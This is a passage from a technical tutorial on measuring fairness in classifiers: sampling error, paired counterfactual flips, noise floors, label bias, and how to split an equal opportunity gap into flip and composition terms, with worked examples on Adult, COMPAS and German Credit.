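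In about 95% of samples, the estimate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true difference. The smaller group usually contributes most of the error.

A 10% test split of German Credit has 100 rows. About 70 of them are people with good credit, of whom about 20 are coded as women (a code that also covers some single men) and about 50 as men. If the classifier accepts 80% of each group, the standard error is 0.089 for the women's rate, 0.057 for the men's, and 0.106 for the difference between them.

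The table shows the same calculation for other 10% splits, using round numbers for the true positive rates. The last column gives the true gap that a test at the 5% significance level would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors.

| Dataset and groups | Qualified people | Assumed rate | Standard error | 95% margin | Detectable gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, sex as coded | 20 and 50 | 0.8 | 0.106 | ±0.21 | 0.30 |
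| German Credit, age | 11 and 59 | 0.8 | 0.131 | ±0.26 | 0.37 |
| COMPAS, race | 128 and 151 | 0.7 | 0.055 | ±0.11 | 0.15 |
| Adult, sex | 177 and 992 | 0.6 | 0.040 | ±0.08 | 0.11 |

A single German Credit split therefore cannot reliably detect a gap of 20 percentage points, and a single Adult split cannot reliably detect a gap of five points. Cross-validation rotates the test split until every row has been tested once. This gives ten times as many test rows and shrinks the margins of error by a factor of about 3.2, to roughly ±0.07 for sex in German Credit and ±0.025 for sex in Adult. For a margin of ±0.05 at a true positive rate of 0.6, an auditor needs about 740 qualified people in each group.

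Software that reports the difference without its sign, such as Fairlearn, biases the estimate upward. If a classifier has no true gap between two groups, chance can only push the unsigned difference above zero, so it averages about 0.8 standard errors, or 0.08 on the German Credit split and 0.03 on the Adult split.

The formula is unreliable when counts are small. If the classifier accepts all 20 women, for example, the formula gives a standard error of zero for their acceptance rate. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, use a formula of this kind only if there are at least 30 accepted and 30 rejected people both inside and outside the group. Otherwise they compute a Bayesian interval, by default treating all acceptance rates as equally plausible before updating on the data. For 20 acceptances out of 20, the interval is 0.84 to 1.00. Their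 main results concern demographic parity, but the method also applies to equal opportunity, which is demographic parity among the qualified.

Ferrara and colleagues also calculated when a group is too small to show a significant disadvantage. If a classifier rejects 30% of the population, a group of ten needs at least six rejections for the disadvantage to be significant. If the classifier rejects 90%, the group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected.

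Sampling error matters most when an audit turns a measure into a pass-fail verdict. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, kept the trained models, records and decision thresholds fixed and changed how computers ran the models, for example by using lower numerical precision. Low-precision configurations changed 6 of the 17 verdicts whose sampling interval contained the pass mark, and none of the other 43. Zhang and Chu noticed this pattern after the fact, but they found a similar one in a second language model, which they tested under a rule fixed in advance. There, 2 of the 5 verdicts whose interval contained the pass mark changed, and none of the other 15 did. In one of those two, the equalized odds difference fell from 0.0515 to 0.0394, which changed the verdict from fail to pass at a tolerance of 0.05.

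### Why paired decisions give more precision

Two groups of different people can have different acceptance rates because one happens to include more borderline cases. A column swap avoids this problem because the same people appear on both sides of the comparison.

Suppose an auditor takes the 177 qualified women in the Adult split and switches their sex entry. The classifier accepts 106 of them as women and 114 as men, because ten gain acceptance and two lose it. The net flip effect is 8/177, or 4.5 percentage points. If $b$ is the share who gain and $c$ the share who lose, its standard error is

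$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}}$$

which comes to 1.9 points. If the two acceptance rates came from separate groups of 177 people, the standard error would be about 5 points, and the same result would be indistinguishable from chance.

McNemar's test checks whether flips go in one direction more often than the other. It uses only the people whose decision changed. Without a systematic effect, each flip is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Twelve tosses split 10 to 2 or more unevenly only 3.9% of the time, so these flips are evidence that the classifier favours men. With fewer than six flips, the test cannot reach the 5% level even if all of them go the same way. In the earlier example of twelve loan applicants, four of the five flips favoured men, but five coin tosses split at least that unevenly 37.5% of the time.

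Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, point out that toolkits such as AIF360 and Fairlearn are not designed for paired data, so auditors who use them on such data lose the precision that pairing provides. In their own hiring audit, they evaluated 90 combinations of a metric and a demographic change. At the 5% level, that many tests of a perfectly fair system would produce four or five false alarms on average, so they corrected for multiple testing.

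If a classifier always gives the same output for the same record, a single column-swap flip proves that it uses the protected attribute. The margin of error applies to the estimate of how common such flips would be among people outside the test set. On the 4,884 rows of the Adult split, a flip rate of 3% has a margin of ±0.5 percentage points, compared with ±8 for the equal opportunity difference. On the 100 rows of the German Credit split, even zero flips would be compatible with a true rate of up to 3%.

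These formulas assume that the pairs are independent. That assumption fails for a matched flip rate if one man is the nearest neighbour of many women. A causal flip rate also has error from the causal model, which no sampling formula covers.

An auditor can use the bootstrap to compare the two measures. The auditor draws many new samples from the test set with replacement, keeping each person's label and both decisions together, and computes both measures on every sample. The spread of the difference between the measures across samples gives the margin of error for that difference. Suppose the Adult split has an equal opportunity difference of 8 points and a net flip effect of 4.5 points. The equal opportunity difference alone has a standard error of 4 points, so chance could explain the 3.5-point gap between the two measures.

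### Classifiers that answer partly at random

Logistic regressions and decision trees normally return the same answer for the same record. Other classifiers involve chance, such as the imaginary LOAN program that accepted a random 30% of purple applicants, or a language model that samples its answers. These can change their decision when given an identical record again, and the rate at which they do so is called the noise floor.

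Suppose a classifier accepts a person with probability $p$ as a woman and $q$ as a man. If the auditor runs it once each way, the two decisions differ with probability

$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) = p + q - 2pq$$

Two runs as a woman differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, and two runs as a man with probability $2q(1-q)$. The average of these two floors is $p + q - p^2 - q^2$. Subtracting it from the flip probability leaves

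$$(p + q - 2pq) - (p + q - p^2 - q^2) = (p-q)^2$$

A shift of 0.1 in someone's chance of acceptance therefore adds only 0.01 to the expected flip rate. If $p$ is 0.6 and $q$ is 0.7, the floors are 0.48 and 0.42. Their average is 0.45, and the expected flip rate is 0.46. An auditor who measured the floor only for women would find a flip rate below the floor of 0.48, despite a real effect.

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, derived this relation for language models that make clinical decisions. They ran one model ten times on each of 16 invented patient cases, without changing anything, and 8.7% of the paired decisions differed. This floor ranged from 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care to 17.9% for advising caution with controlled substances, a decision for which the model had no criteria. Across six models, it ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. Turning off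 random sampling removed the floor for three of the four locally run models, but a model hosted by an outside company still sometimes gave different decisions on the same case. The study measured only the floor, so it gives no evidence about demographic bias in these models.

The net direction of flips is much easier to detect than an excess of flips. With acceptance probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, 28% of people would gain acceptance and 18% would lose it, so the net flip effect is the full 10 points. A sample of about 350 people would be enough to detect this effect four times out of five, but detecting the one-point excess in the flip rate as reliably would take about 19,500, even if the auditor knew the floor exactly. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend McNemar's test for this reason, although they note that it can miss effects that go in opposite directions for different people.

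An auditor who controls the random numbers can do better by using the same number in both runs. Suppose the classifier accepts someone whenever a random number between 0 and 1 falls below their acceptance probability. The decision then flips only when that number lies between $p$ and $q$, so the noise floor is zero and the flip rate is 10%.

Random variation alone makes the gap between the highest and lowest scores larger when there are more groups. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, measured this gap across six groups. In an early draft they divided it by the gap between two runs on the same record and took the resulting ratio, about 2.4, as evidence of substantial disparity. But the range of six random draws averages 2.25 times the gap between two, so a perfectly fair system would have given nearly the same ratio. The right baseline is the range of six runs on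 the same record.

### Flips between equally accurate models

A decision can also change because the bank happened to train a different model. Such a flip doesn't measure the effect of the applicant's sex or race, but it shows that the decision was partly arbitrary. An auditor who retrains the classifier between scoring the original records and scoring the ones with sex or race switched will count both kinds of flip together.

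Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, estimated how common these arbitrary flips are. They started from the most accurate predictions they could make and considered every alternative set of decisions that would lose at most a given amount of accuracy. When the allowed loss was two percentage points, a random alternative changed 12% of the predictions in German Credit, 7% in Adult and 5% in Heritage Health, a dataset for predicting hospital stays. The alternatives include decisions that no ordinary training method would produce, so these figures may not match what a bank would see after retraining its model.

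The risk of a flip depends on how certain a person's outcome is. If someone has probability $p$ of a positive label, then in a large dataset a random alternative changes their prediction with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{C|2p-1|}}$$

where $C$ depends on the dataset and the tolerance. This is one half for a person whose outcome is a toss-up, and it falls towards zero as the outcome becomes more certain.

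Gaps between groups also vary widely among models of nearly equal accuracy. Dai and colleagues could eliminate the demographic parity difference while losing less than half a point of accuracy on German Credit and Heritage Health, and slightly more than two points on Adult. The results for gaps in true and false positive rates were very similar. Dai and colleagues coded high risk as the positive label in German Credit, so the equal opportunity difference as defined here corresponds to their gap in false positive rates.

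Removing a gap between groups can make their rates of arbitrary flips less equal. At a tolerance of 0.4 points in German Credit, random alternatives changed 6.2% of predictions for the people coded as women and 5.1% for those coded as men. The alternative that removed the demographic parity difference changed 11.6% for women and 3.3% for men.

Retraining can also change individual predictions. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023), Cooper, Lee and colleagues trained 101 random forests on resamples of the same training data. For nearly a quarter of the COMPAS test cases, the models split about evenly between the two predictions. Most predictions for Adult were stable, though less so for men than for women.

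Even the hardware can affect a model's decisions. When Zhang and Chu ran a language model on two graphics processors with slightly less precise arithmetic, 41 of 204,204 decisions changed on one and 39 on the other. Only 38% of the people affected on either processor were affected on both.

Instability of this kind can change an audit's advice. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) simulated audits that recommend one of five training methods for predictions from US census data. Repeating an audit with a different random seed, the number that sets a program's random choices, changed the recommendation in 53.8% of comparisons. Hiding some or all of the race and sex labels changed it in only 37.3%, so without the rerun the missing labels would have seemed to matter more than they did. The new seed also changed which rows the audit sampled, so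 the 53.8% includes sampling error. The audits chose between methods using equalized odds, demographic parity and worst-group accuracy, so the figure doesn't directly measure the stability of the equal opportunity difference.

### Errors in the labels

A larger sample reduces chance error but does not correct wrong labels. Calculating the equal opportunity difference assumes that the recorded labels are correct. In COMPAS, the label records whether police arrested a defendant again, not whether the defendant committed another crime.

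Suppose there are two groups of 100 defendants, and 50 people in each group reoffend. In both groups, the classifier predicts no further crime for 80% of those who don't reoffend and 30% of those who do, so its error rates are the same for both. But police arrest 80% of the reoffenders in group A and only 40% in group B, and reoffenders who aren't arrested are recorded as non-reoffenders.

| | Group A | Group B |
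|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | 50, of whom 40 get a favourable prediction | 50, of whom 40 get a favourable prediction |
| Reoffended without arrest | 10, of whom 3 get a favourable prediction | 30, of whom 9 get a favourable prediction |
| Recorded as qualified | 60, of whom 43 get a favourable prediction | 80, of whom 49 get a favourable prediction |
| Measured true positive rate | 71.7% | 61.3% |

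The measured gap is about 10 points, although the true gap is zero, and it makes the classifier look biased in favour of the more heavily policed group. An audit of a million defendants would find the same false gap with a tiny margin of error.

Counting flips over all applicants avoids this problem. Wrong labels can still affect what the classifier learns in training, and they also affect the flip rate if the auditor counts flips only among people labeled as qualified.

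Researchers rarely have a second, better set of labels to check against. In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) used a dataset of 856 students that includes both people's guesses about how each student would do at school and the actual results. They trained classifiers on the guesses, applied methods for reducing unfairness, and tested them against both sets of labels. Fairer classifiers were less accurate when judged by the guesses but more accurate when judged by the actual results. The methods with the best trade-off on the guesses did worse on the actual results.

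Biased labels can therefore make a useful correction look harmful. This finding comes from one small dataset, and the actual results may be biased too, though probably less than the guesses. Defrance and colleagues measured unfairness as a relative deviation from the overall rate, so their values cannot be compared with an equal opportunity difference.

### Difference or ratio

Two error rates can look close when an auditor takes their difference but far apart when the auditor takes their ratio. In *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024) give the example of false positive rates of 1% and 2%, which differ by only one percentage point although one is twice as high as the other. They also asked five teams why they had used differences, and all five said they had followed earlier work.

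For equal opportunity, the ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts acceptances or rejections. If a bank accepts 98% of qualified men and 96% of qualified women, the difference is two percentage points either way. The ratio of the acceptance rates is 0.98, which suggests near equality, but the bank rejects qualified women twice as often as qualified men (4% compared with 2%).

Yeh and colleagues generally prefer ratios and advise researchers who use differences to report both. Reporting both is sensible, but ratios of small rates are unstable. Among the 20 women in the German Credit split, one extra rejection could double the rejection rate.

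### A checklist for reporting

An audit that reports either measure should include the following:

- The test split: how many rows it contains, and whether the auditor used cross-validation.
- The seeds: how many models the auditor trained and how much the results varied. This variation doesn't replace a margin of error, because five models tested on the same 20 women share the same sampling error.
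- The thresholds: the score needed for acceptance and any pass mark for the audit, both fixed before the auditor sees the test results.
- The intervals: a 95% interval for each measure, the method behind it and the number of tests. If the classifier answers partly at random, the noise floor for both versions of the record belongs here too.
- The counts: the numbers of qualified and accepted people in each group, the number accepted among the qualified, and the flips in each direction.
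- The comparison: whether the result is a difference or a ratio, which group comes first, and both underlying rates.

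## Working out how much of the gap the flips explain

An equal opportunity difference can have two sources. The classifier may respond to the entry for sex, so that the same record gets a different decision when that entry is changed. Qualified men and qualified women may also differ in their other features, so that a rule that ignores sex still accepts a larger share of one group. A column swap lets an auditor separate the two sources exactly, because it gives the classifier's decision on every record under both entries.

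### Splitting the difference into two terms

Write $f(x,a)$ for the decision on someone with features $x$ when the column for sex contains $a$ (1 for men, 0 for women). Call $f(x,1)$ the men's rule and $f(x,0)$ the women's rule. They are the same classifier with a different entry in one column. The two true positive rates are then

$$\mathrm{TPR}_1 = E[f(X,1) \mid A=1, Y=1], \qquad \mathrm{TPR}_0 = E[f(X,0) \mid A=0, Y=1]$$

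where $E$ is the average over the people described after the bar. Now take a third average, the share of qualified women whom the men's rule would accept. Subtracting it from $\mathrm{TPR}_1 - \mathrm{TPR}_0$ and adding it back gives

$$\mathrm{TPR}_1 - \mathrm{TPR}_0 = \underbrace{E[f(X,1) - f(X,0) \mid A=0, Y=1]}_{\text{net flip effect}} + \underbrace{E[f(X,1) \mid A=1, Y=1] - E[f(X,1) \mid A=0, Y=1]}_{\text{composition gap}}$$

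The net flip effect is the share of qualified women who would gain acceptance if their entry changed to "man", minus the share who would lose it. The composition gap is the difference that remains when the model applies the men's rule to everyone. In the invented Adult audit with an equal opportunity difference of 8 points and a net flip effect of 4.5, the composition gap is the other 3.5 points.

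The identity is arithmetic, so it holds for any classifier and any test set. Dropping the condition $Y=1$ splits the demographic parity difference in the same way, and replacing it with $Y=0$ splits the gap in false positive rates.

Economists have long used the same split, the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, to study wage differences between groups. *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities* (2017) gives the usual names for its terms. The "composition effect" comes from differences in characteristics such as education, and the "structure effect" is the part those characteristics can't explain. A labour economist has to estimate, usually by regression, what women would earn if employers paid them as they pay men, whereas an auditor can get the corresponding predictions directly by running the classifier with the group attribute flipped.

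The classifier's output may still be poor for unrealistic records, such as the male wives that a swap creates in Adult. If that output is arbitrary, the two terms still sum to the gap, but part of the gap moves from one term to the other.

### Three lending rules compared

Suppose 100 qualified men and 100 qualified women apply to a bank. Three different lending rules show how the terms can combine.

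The bank accepts everyone above a single income threshold and ignores sex. It accepts 80 of the men and 50 of the women. The equal opportunity difference is 0.30, and no decision flips.

The bank lowers the income threshold for women until it accepts 80 of them, the same number as men, which brings the equal opportunity difference to zero. But 30 of the accepted women would fail the men's threshold, and 10 of the rejected men would pass the women's, so the flip rate is 40 out of 200, or 20%.

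**Offsetting flips.** The men and women have identical features. Among applicants with the same finances, the bank prefers older men to younger men and younger women to older women. Changing the entry to "man" would help 20 women and hurt 20 other women, so both groups have the same true positive rate even though 40% of the women flip.

The table gives the calculation for each rule, assuming the bank with offsetting flips accepts 60 people from each group. The last column covers the eight qualified people among the twelve loan applicants from the earlier example.

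| | One threshold | Lower threshold for women | Offsetting flips | Twelve applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men's rule accepts, of qualified men | 80% | 80% | 60% | 75% |
| Women's rule accepts, of qualified women | 50% | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| Men's rule accepts, of qualified women | 50% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| Women's rule accepts, of qualified men | 80% | 90% | 60% | 50% |
| Equal opportunity difference | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
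| Flip rate among the qualified | 0% | 20% | 40% | 37.5% |
| Net flip effect among women + composition gap under the men's rule | 0 + 0.30 | −0.30 + 0.30 | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0.25 |
| Net flip effect among men + composition gap under the women's rule | 0 + 0.30 | −0.10 + 0.10 | 0 + 0 | 0.25 + 0 |

When a model ignores the protected attribute and applies one threshold to everyone, the whole equal opportunity difference is a composition gap. Proxy features can produce such a gap on their own, which is why Hardt and colleagues dismissed "fairness through unawareness", the idea that a model is automatically fair if it ignores the protected attribute.

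With one-to-one matching, as in the work of Black and colleagues, the net flip effect would instead account for the whole 0.30, because each man in the comparison keeps his own income. Matched flips therefore balance whenever the true positive rates are equal, whereas column-swap flips can be unbalanced even then. In the example with a lower threshold for women, the true positive rates are equal, but all 30 women who flip would lose their positive prediction if their recorded sex were changed to male.

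The bank with the lower threshold and the bank with offsetting flips both have an equal opportunity difference of zero. The first bank uses sex to counter a difference in incomes, while the second has no such difference to counter but still makes decisions that depend on sex for 40% of applicants. The flip rate shows that both banks use sex, but the two terms of the identity are needed to work out how the flips affect the gap.

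The Adult decision tree that Galhotra and colleagues tested resembles the bank with offsetting flips. Its group score for gender was 0.52%, and its flip rate was 11.27%. Their artificial inputs leave no composition gap, so the 0.52 points must be the net effect of the flips. About 5.9% of the combinations therefore got a favourable decision only for one gender, and about 5.4% only for the other.

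### Choosing which rule is the base

The composition gap above uses the men's rule as its base. An auditor can equally well use the women's rule and count flips among qualified men:

$$\mathrm{TPR}_1 - \mathrm{TPR}_0 = E[f(X,1) - f(X,0) \mid A=1, Y=1] + E[f(X,0) \mid A=1, Y=1] - E[f(X,0) \mid A=0, Y=1]$$

The choice of base rule doesn't change the total gap, but it can completely change how much of the gap the flips explain. For the twelve applicants, flips explain none of it if the men's rule is the base, because changing the entry from woman to man would make one of the four qualified women gain and one lose. If the women's rule is the base, flips explain the full 0.25, because changing the entry from man to woman would make one of the four qualified men lose and none gain. The two splits agree only if changing the entry has the same average effect on the qualified people of both groups.

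*Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) examines how often the choice of base matters in real data. It compares deaths among male and female intensive care patients in 139 overlapping subsets of a hospital dataset. At least one term of the decomposition changed sign with the base in 27 subsets using linear regression, and in 76 using TabPFN, a neural network pretrained for tabular data. Only 2 and 19 of these reversals, respectively, were significant at the 5% level, so most could be noise.

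In the subset of patients with a moderately raised heart rate, men's mortality was 3.5 points higher than women's. The men's worse condition on admission added 2.1 points to this gap when calculated with the women's relation between risk factors and death, but reduced it by 0.7 points when calculated with the men's relation. The 0.7-point reduction was not distinguishable from zero.

These results come from estimated regressions. An auditor who can run the classifier avoids the estimation error, but the results still depend on the base. If a classifier adds a fixed number of points to men's scores, every flip goes the same way, so changing the base can change the size of the net flip effect but not its sign. The composition gap can still change sign, and both can change sign if the classifier weighs other features differently for men and women.

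Quintero and colleagues recommend always reporting both splits and not averaging them, because the average of a positive and a negative term hides the disagreement. For the twelve applicants, the average would attribute exactly half of the difference to flips, which neither split supports.

### The split on COMPAS and Adult

Published audits rarely give the decomposition, but Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, reports enough to reconstruct it for COMPAS. The figures are for acceptance rates, so they split the demographic parity difference. Barach trained a logistic regression with race as an input, then set race to white for all 1,584 defendants in the test set and ran the model again.

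The model gave white defendants a favourable prediction 27.2 percentage points more often than Black defendants. The ratio of the two rates was 0.645, which implies rates of about 77% and 49%. Setting race to white changed 2.65% of all predictions from unfavourable to favourable. Black defendants make up 60% of the data, so about 4.4% of them gained a favourable prediction. This net flip effect of about 4.4 points explains roughly a sixth of the difference. The remaining 23 points or so are the composition gap, which comes from the other inputs, such as age and prior offences.

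The effects of flipping race on individual decisions add up only to the part of the gap that comes from the model's direct use of the race column, which can be small. On COMPAS, the average effect on a Black defendant's score was 1.21 points out of 100, while the gap in predictions was 27 percentage points. These results do not support Barach's conclusion that the individual effects add up to the disparity between the groups.

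On Adult, Barach changed sex, race and an indicator for being 40 or older all at once. Women's acceptance rate rose from 7.8% to 44.9% of men's, so a sizeable composition gap remained under the common rule. Of all decisions, 7.1% flipped to rejection and only 0.9% to acceptance, for a total of 8.0%. The share of people accepted would therefore fall from 12.8% to about 6.6%, which is a reason to report the underlying rates next to any ratio.

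The identity can isolate direct use of race, but it doesn't distinguish a composition gap that comes from something race affects from one that comes from something merely correlated with race. In *Equality of Opportunity in Classification*, Zhang and Bareinboim (2018) imagine a population in which race, prior convictions and a demographic feature such as age always take the same value. One classifier uses only race, another uses only convictions, which race affects in their example, and a third uses only the demographic feature, which is merely correlated with race. All three make identical predictions and produce the largest possible gap in false positive rates. Changing the race column flips all of the first classifier's decisions and none of the other two's.

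Zhang and Bareinboim prove a finer split of error-rate gaps that does make this distinction. Its direct term is the net flip effect of a column swap. Its other two terms split the composition gap into a part due to features that race affects and a part due to features that it doesn't. Estimating those two terms requires causal assumptions that the identity for column swaps doesn't need.

### What a low flip rate rules out

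Flips in opposite directions cancel in the net flip effect, so its size can't exceed the flip rate. It follows that

$$\left| (\mathrm{TPR}_1 - \mathrm{TPR}_0) - \text{composition gap} \right| \le \text{flip rate among qualified women}$$

when the men's rule is the base. If 2% of qualified women flip, the equal opportunity difference lies within two points of the composition gap. That limit says nothing about the size of the gap itself, which could be zero or 50 points. The bank with one threshold has a flip rate of zero and a difference of 0.30.

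The bound also requires the flip rate among qualified women, whereas audits often report a single rate for everyone. An overall rate can hide a much higher one in a small group. If the group makes up a share $s$ of the people tested and the overall flip rate is $r$, then

$$\text{flip rate in the group} \le \frac{r}{s}$$

with a ceiling of 100%. High-earning women are about 3.6% of Adult, so an overall flip rate of 1% permits a rate of up to 28% among them. In a test split of 4,884 rows, that would be 49 flips, all of them among the 177 qualified women.

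The table applies the same calculation to the group counts given earlier for the standard datasets.

| Qualified members of the group | Share of the dataset | Highest flip rate among them if 1% flip overall | Overall flip rate needed to guarantee at most 5% among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: women | 3.6% | 28% | 0.18% |
| Adult: non-white people | 2.2% | 45% | 0.11% |
| German Credit: people aged 25 or younger | 11.0% | 9% | 0.55% |
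| COMPAS: non-Caucasian defendants | 28.7% | 3.5% | 1.43% |

These are worst cases, but some concentration is likely. A decision flips only if its score is close enough to the threshold for the changed entry to move it across. On Adult, Barach found that a randomly chosen flipped decision was closer to the threshold than a randomly chosen unflipped one 88% of the time. Most people in Adult are low earners, and a reasonably accurate classifier scores many of them too far below the threshold for their decisions to flip.

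The flips could also all be among unqualified people, in which case even a high overall flip rate would have no effect on the equal opportunity difference. An auditor who has the labels can check this by counting flips separately among the qualified members of each group.

### Unequal benefits between and within groups

Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, offer another way to relate group and individual fairness. They take an index that economists use for income inequality and apply it to the benefit that each person receives from a classifier:

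$$b_i = \hat{y}_i - y_i + 1$$

An unqualified person whom the classifier accepts gets 2, anyone it classifies correctly gets 1, and a qualified person whom it rejects gets 0. With $\mu$ as the average benefit, the index they use in their experiments is

$$I = \frac{1}{2n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ \left( \frac{b_i}{\mu} \right)^2 - 1 \right]$$

The index is zero when everyone receives the same benefit. It is exactly the sum of a between-group part and a within-group part. The between-group part is the index recomputed after replacing each person's benefit with their group's average. The within-group part is a weighted sum of the inequality inside each group.

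Among the 200 qualified applicants at the bank with one threshold, the index is 0.27, and the between-group part is only 0.03. A 30-point difference in true positive rates makes up about a tenth of the total, so a small between-group share doesn't mean that the gap is small. Speicher and colleagues found an even smaller share on COMPAS. When they varied the threshold of a logistic regression, total unfairness reached almost 0.6, but the part between race and gender groups never exceeded about 0.01.

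The between-group part also differs from an equal opportunity difference because it counts errors as a share of the whole group rather than of its qualified members. Jin, Gim and colleagues (2023) show in *A Fair Empirical Risk Minimization with Generalized Entropy* that equal error shares coincide with equalized odds when the groups contain the same proportion of qualified people. In Adult, a larger proportion of men than women are high earners, so a classifier that accepts 60% of high earners of each sex has an equal opportunity difference of zero but wrongly rejects 12% of all men and 4% of all women.

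The between-group part also depends on group size. In an example from Speicher and colleagues, one group contains 70% of the unqualified people and has a false positive rate of 0.8, while the other has a rate of 0.6. If a correct rejection counts as a benefit of 1 and a false acceptance as 0, the between-group part is 0.06. If the groups swap rates, it falls to 0.04, though the gap is still 0.2.

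Their main finding is that reducing one part can raise the other. Suppose one classifier has the lowest total unfairness at a required level of accuracy, and minimising the between-group part alone leads to a second classifier with a smaller between-group part. The second classifier must have more unfairness within groups, and enough to raise the total, because otherwise the first would not have had the lowest total.

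Speicher and colleagues also observed the effect in COMPAS data on 5,786 defendants. They trained logistic regressions under increasingly strict limits on the gap in false negative rates between white and non-white defendants. They coded not reoffending as the positive label, so tightening these limits reduces the equal opportunity difference. As the limits tightened, inequality of benefits among white defendants rose almost steadily, and total unfairness rose over part of the range.

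The index contains no information about flips, so this is not evidence that closing a gap between groups causes more flips. The bank with offsetting flips has an index of 0.33 among its qualified applicants and a flip rate of 40%. A bank that ignored sex and accepted 60 people from each group would have the same index but a flip rate of zero. The within-group part and the flip rate can also move in opposite directions. When the bank with one threshold lowers it for women, the flip rate rises from zero to 20%, while the within-group part falls from 0.24 to 0.13 because fewer qualified women are denied loans.

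## Causal conditions under which the measures coincide

Even when changing only the protected attribute's column flips no predictions, the equal opportunity difference can still be large because the groups differ in other features. A causal change also recomputes the features that the protected attribute affects, which leaves fewer differences between the groups to create a gap. If none remain, a causal flip rate of zero implies a group gap of zero. For demographic parity, this requires an assumption about how people come to be in each group. Equal opportunity also requires an assumption about the labels that is hard to defend for the standard datasets.

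### A bound for demographic parity

Let $\hat{Y}_1$ be the decision that someone would receive as a man and $\hat{Y}_0$ the decision that the same person would receive as a woman. Assume that nothing confounds sex, so that the men and women in the data would fare alike on average if they had the same sex. The men then show how everyone would fare as a man, and the women how everyone would fare as a woman, as if a coin toss had assigned each person's sex. Statisticians call this assumption ignorability. It follows that

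$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0) = P(\hat{Y}_1=1) - P(\hat{Y}_0=1)$$

$$= P(\hat{Y}_1=1,\ \hat{Y}_0=0) - P(\hat{Y}_1=0,\ \hat{Y}_0=1)$$

because people whom the classifier accepts either way cancel out. The last line is the share of people accepted only as men minus the share accepted only as women. The causal flip rate is the sum of the same two shares, so the demographic parity difference cannot exceed it. If the classifier accepts 6% of people only as men and 2% only as women, the flip rate is 8% and the difference is 4 points.

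The bound holds in only one direction. Kusner and colleagues point out that a rule about average effects would allow a classifier to discriminate strongly against half the population and in favour of the other half.

A group gap sets a minimum for the flip rate. In 1973, the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44.2% of its 8,442 male applicants for graduate study and 34.6% of its 4,321 female applicants. If nothing confounds sex among the applicants, at least 9.6% of them would have received a different decision had they been the other sex.

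Some of those flips would have come from applying to a different department. Women tended to apply to departments that were hard to get into, and Peter Bickel and colleagues found no significant difference between the sexes within departments. An auditor who considers the choice of department legitimate would hold it fixed by testing for a difference within each department. Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, proved that several causal definitions of fairness lead to this test if there is no confounding. Passing it therefore doesn't show which of those definitions the admissions process met.

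### Why equal opportunity needs another condition

The argument for demographic parity breaks down among qualified people if the protected attribute affects the label. Let $Y_1$ be the label that someone would have as a man and $Y_0$ the label that the same person would have as a woman. Without confounding,

$$\mathrm{TPR}_1 = P(\hat{Y}_1=1 \mid Y_1=1), \qquad \mathrm{TPR}_0 = P(\hat{Y}_0=1 \mid Y_0=1)$$

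The true positive rate for men covers people who would be qualified if they were men, and the rate for women covers people who would be qualified if they were women. These groups can contain different people, so the two rates can differ even if no decision flips.

In the Adult dataset, 30.4% of men and 10.9% of women earn over $50,000. Suppose that this whole difference is an effect of sex and that nobody would earn more as a woman than as a man. Suppose also that a classifier accepts the 20% of people with the best earning prospects, judged only by features that sex does not affect. Then changing a person's sex would not flip any decision, and the classifier accepts the same share of men and women.

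| Would earn over 50,000 dollars | People per 1,000 | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| As a man or as a woman | 109 | 109 |
| Only as a man | 195 | 91 |
| Neither | 696 | 0 |

The true positive rate is 100% (109/109) for women and 66% (200/304) for men. The equal opportunity difference is therefore −34 points, in favour of women, although the causal flip rate is zero. Women in this example need better prospects than men to become high earners, so the classifier recognises high-earning women more easily.

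Other classifiers without flips could do worse. One that accepts only the 109 people in the top row has a difference of −64 points, and one that accepts only the 195 in the second row has a difference of +64. In general, if $q_1$ is the share of people who would be qualified as men, $q_0$ the share who would be qualified as women and $q_{\text{both}}$ the share who would be qualified either way, then

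$$|\mathrm{TPR}_1 - \mathrm{TPR}_0| \le \text{causal flip rate among qualified men} + 1 - \frac{q_{\text{both}}}{\max(q_1, q_0)}$$

For Adult, the term after the flip rate is 1 − 109/304, or 0.64. It would be larger if some people would be high earners only as women. If sex accounts for the whole difference in earnings, a causal flip rate of zero therefore guarantees very little about the equal opportunity difference.

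Kusner and colleagues see this as a reason to distrust the label. If group membership affects who earns well or repays a loan, they would want the classifier to predict something that group membership does not affect. Equal opportunity leaves out women who would have earned well had they been men, because their recorded labels classify them as unqualified.

If the protected attribute does not affect the label, $Y_1$ and $Y_0$ are the same, and both true positive rates are calculated over the same kinds of people. The equal opportunity difference then equals the net causal flip effect among the qualified, so it cannot exceed their flip rate. The red-car insurance example meets this condition, because race affects the colour of a driver's car but not the risk of an accident. Kusner and colleagues note that the model that uses race to correct for car colour satisfies demographic parity, equal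 opportunity and counterfactual fairness.

Auditors can partly test this condition. If the attribute has no effect on the label and nothing confounds the two, each group should have the same share of qualified people. In Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, the recorded shares differ for every protected attribute listed earlier.

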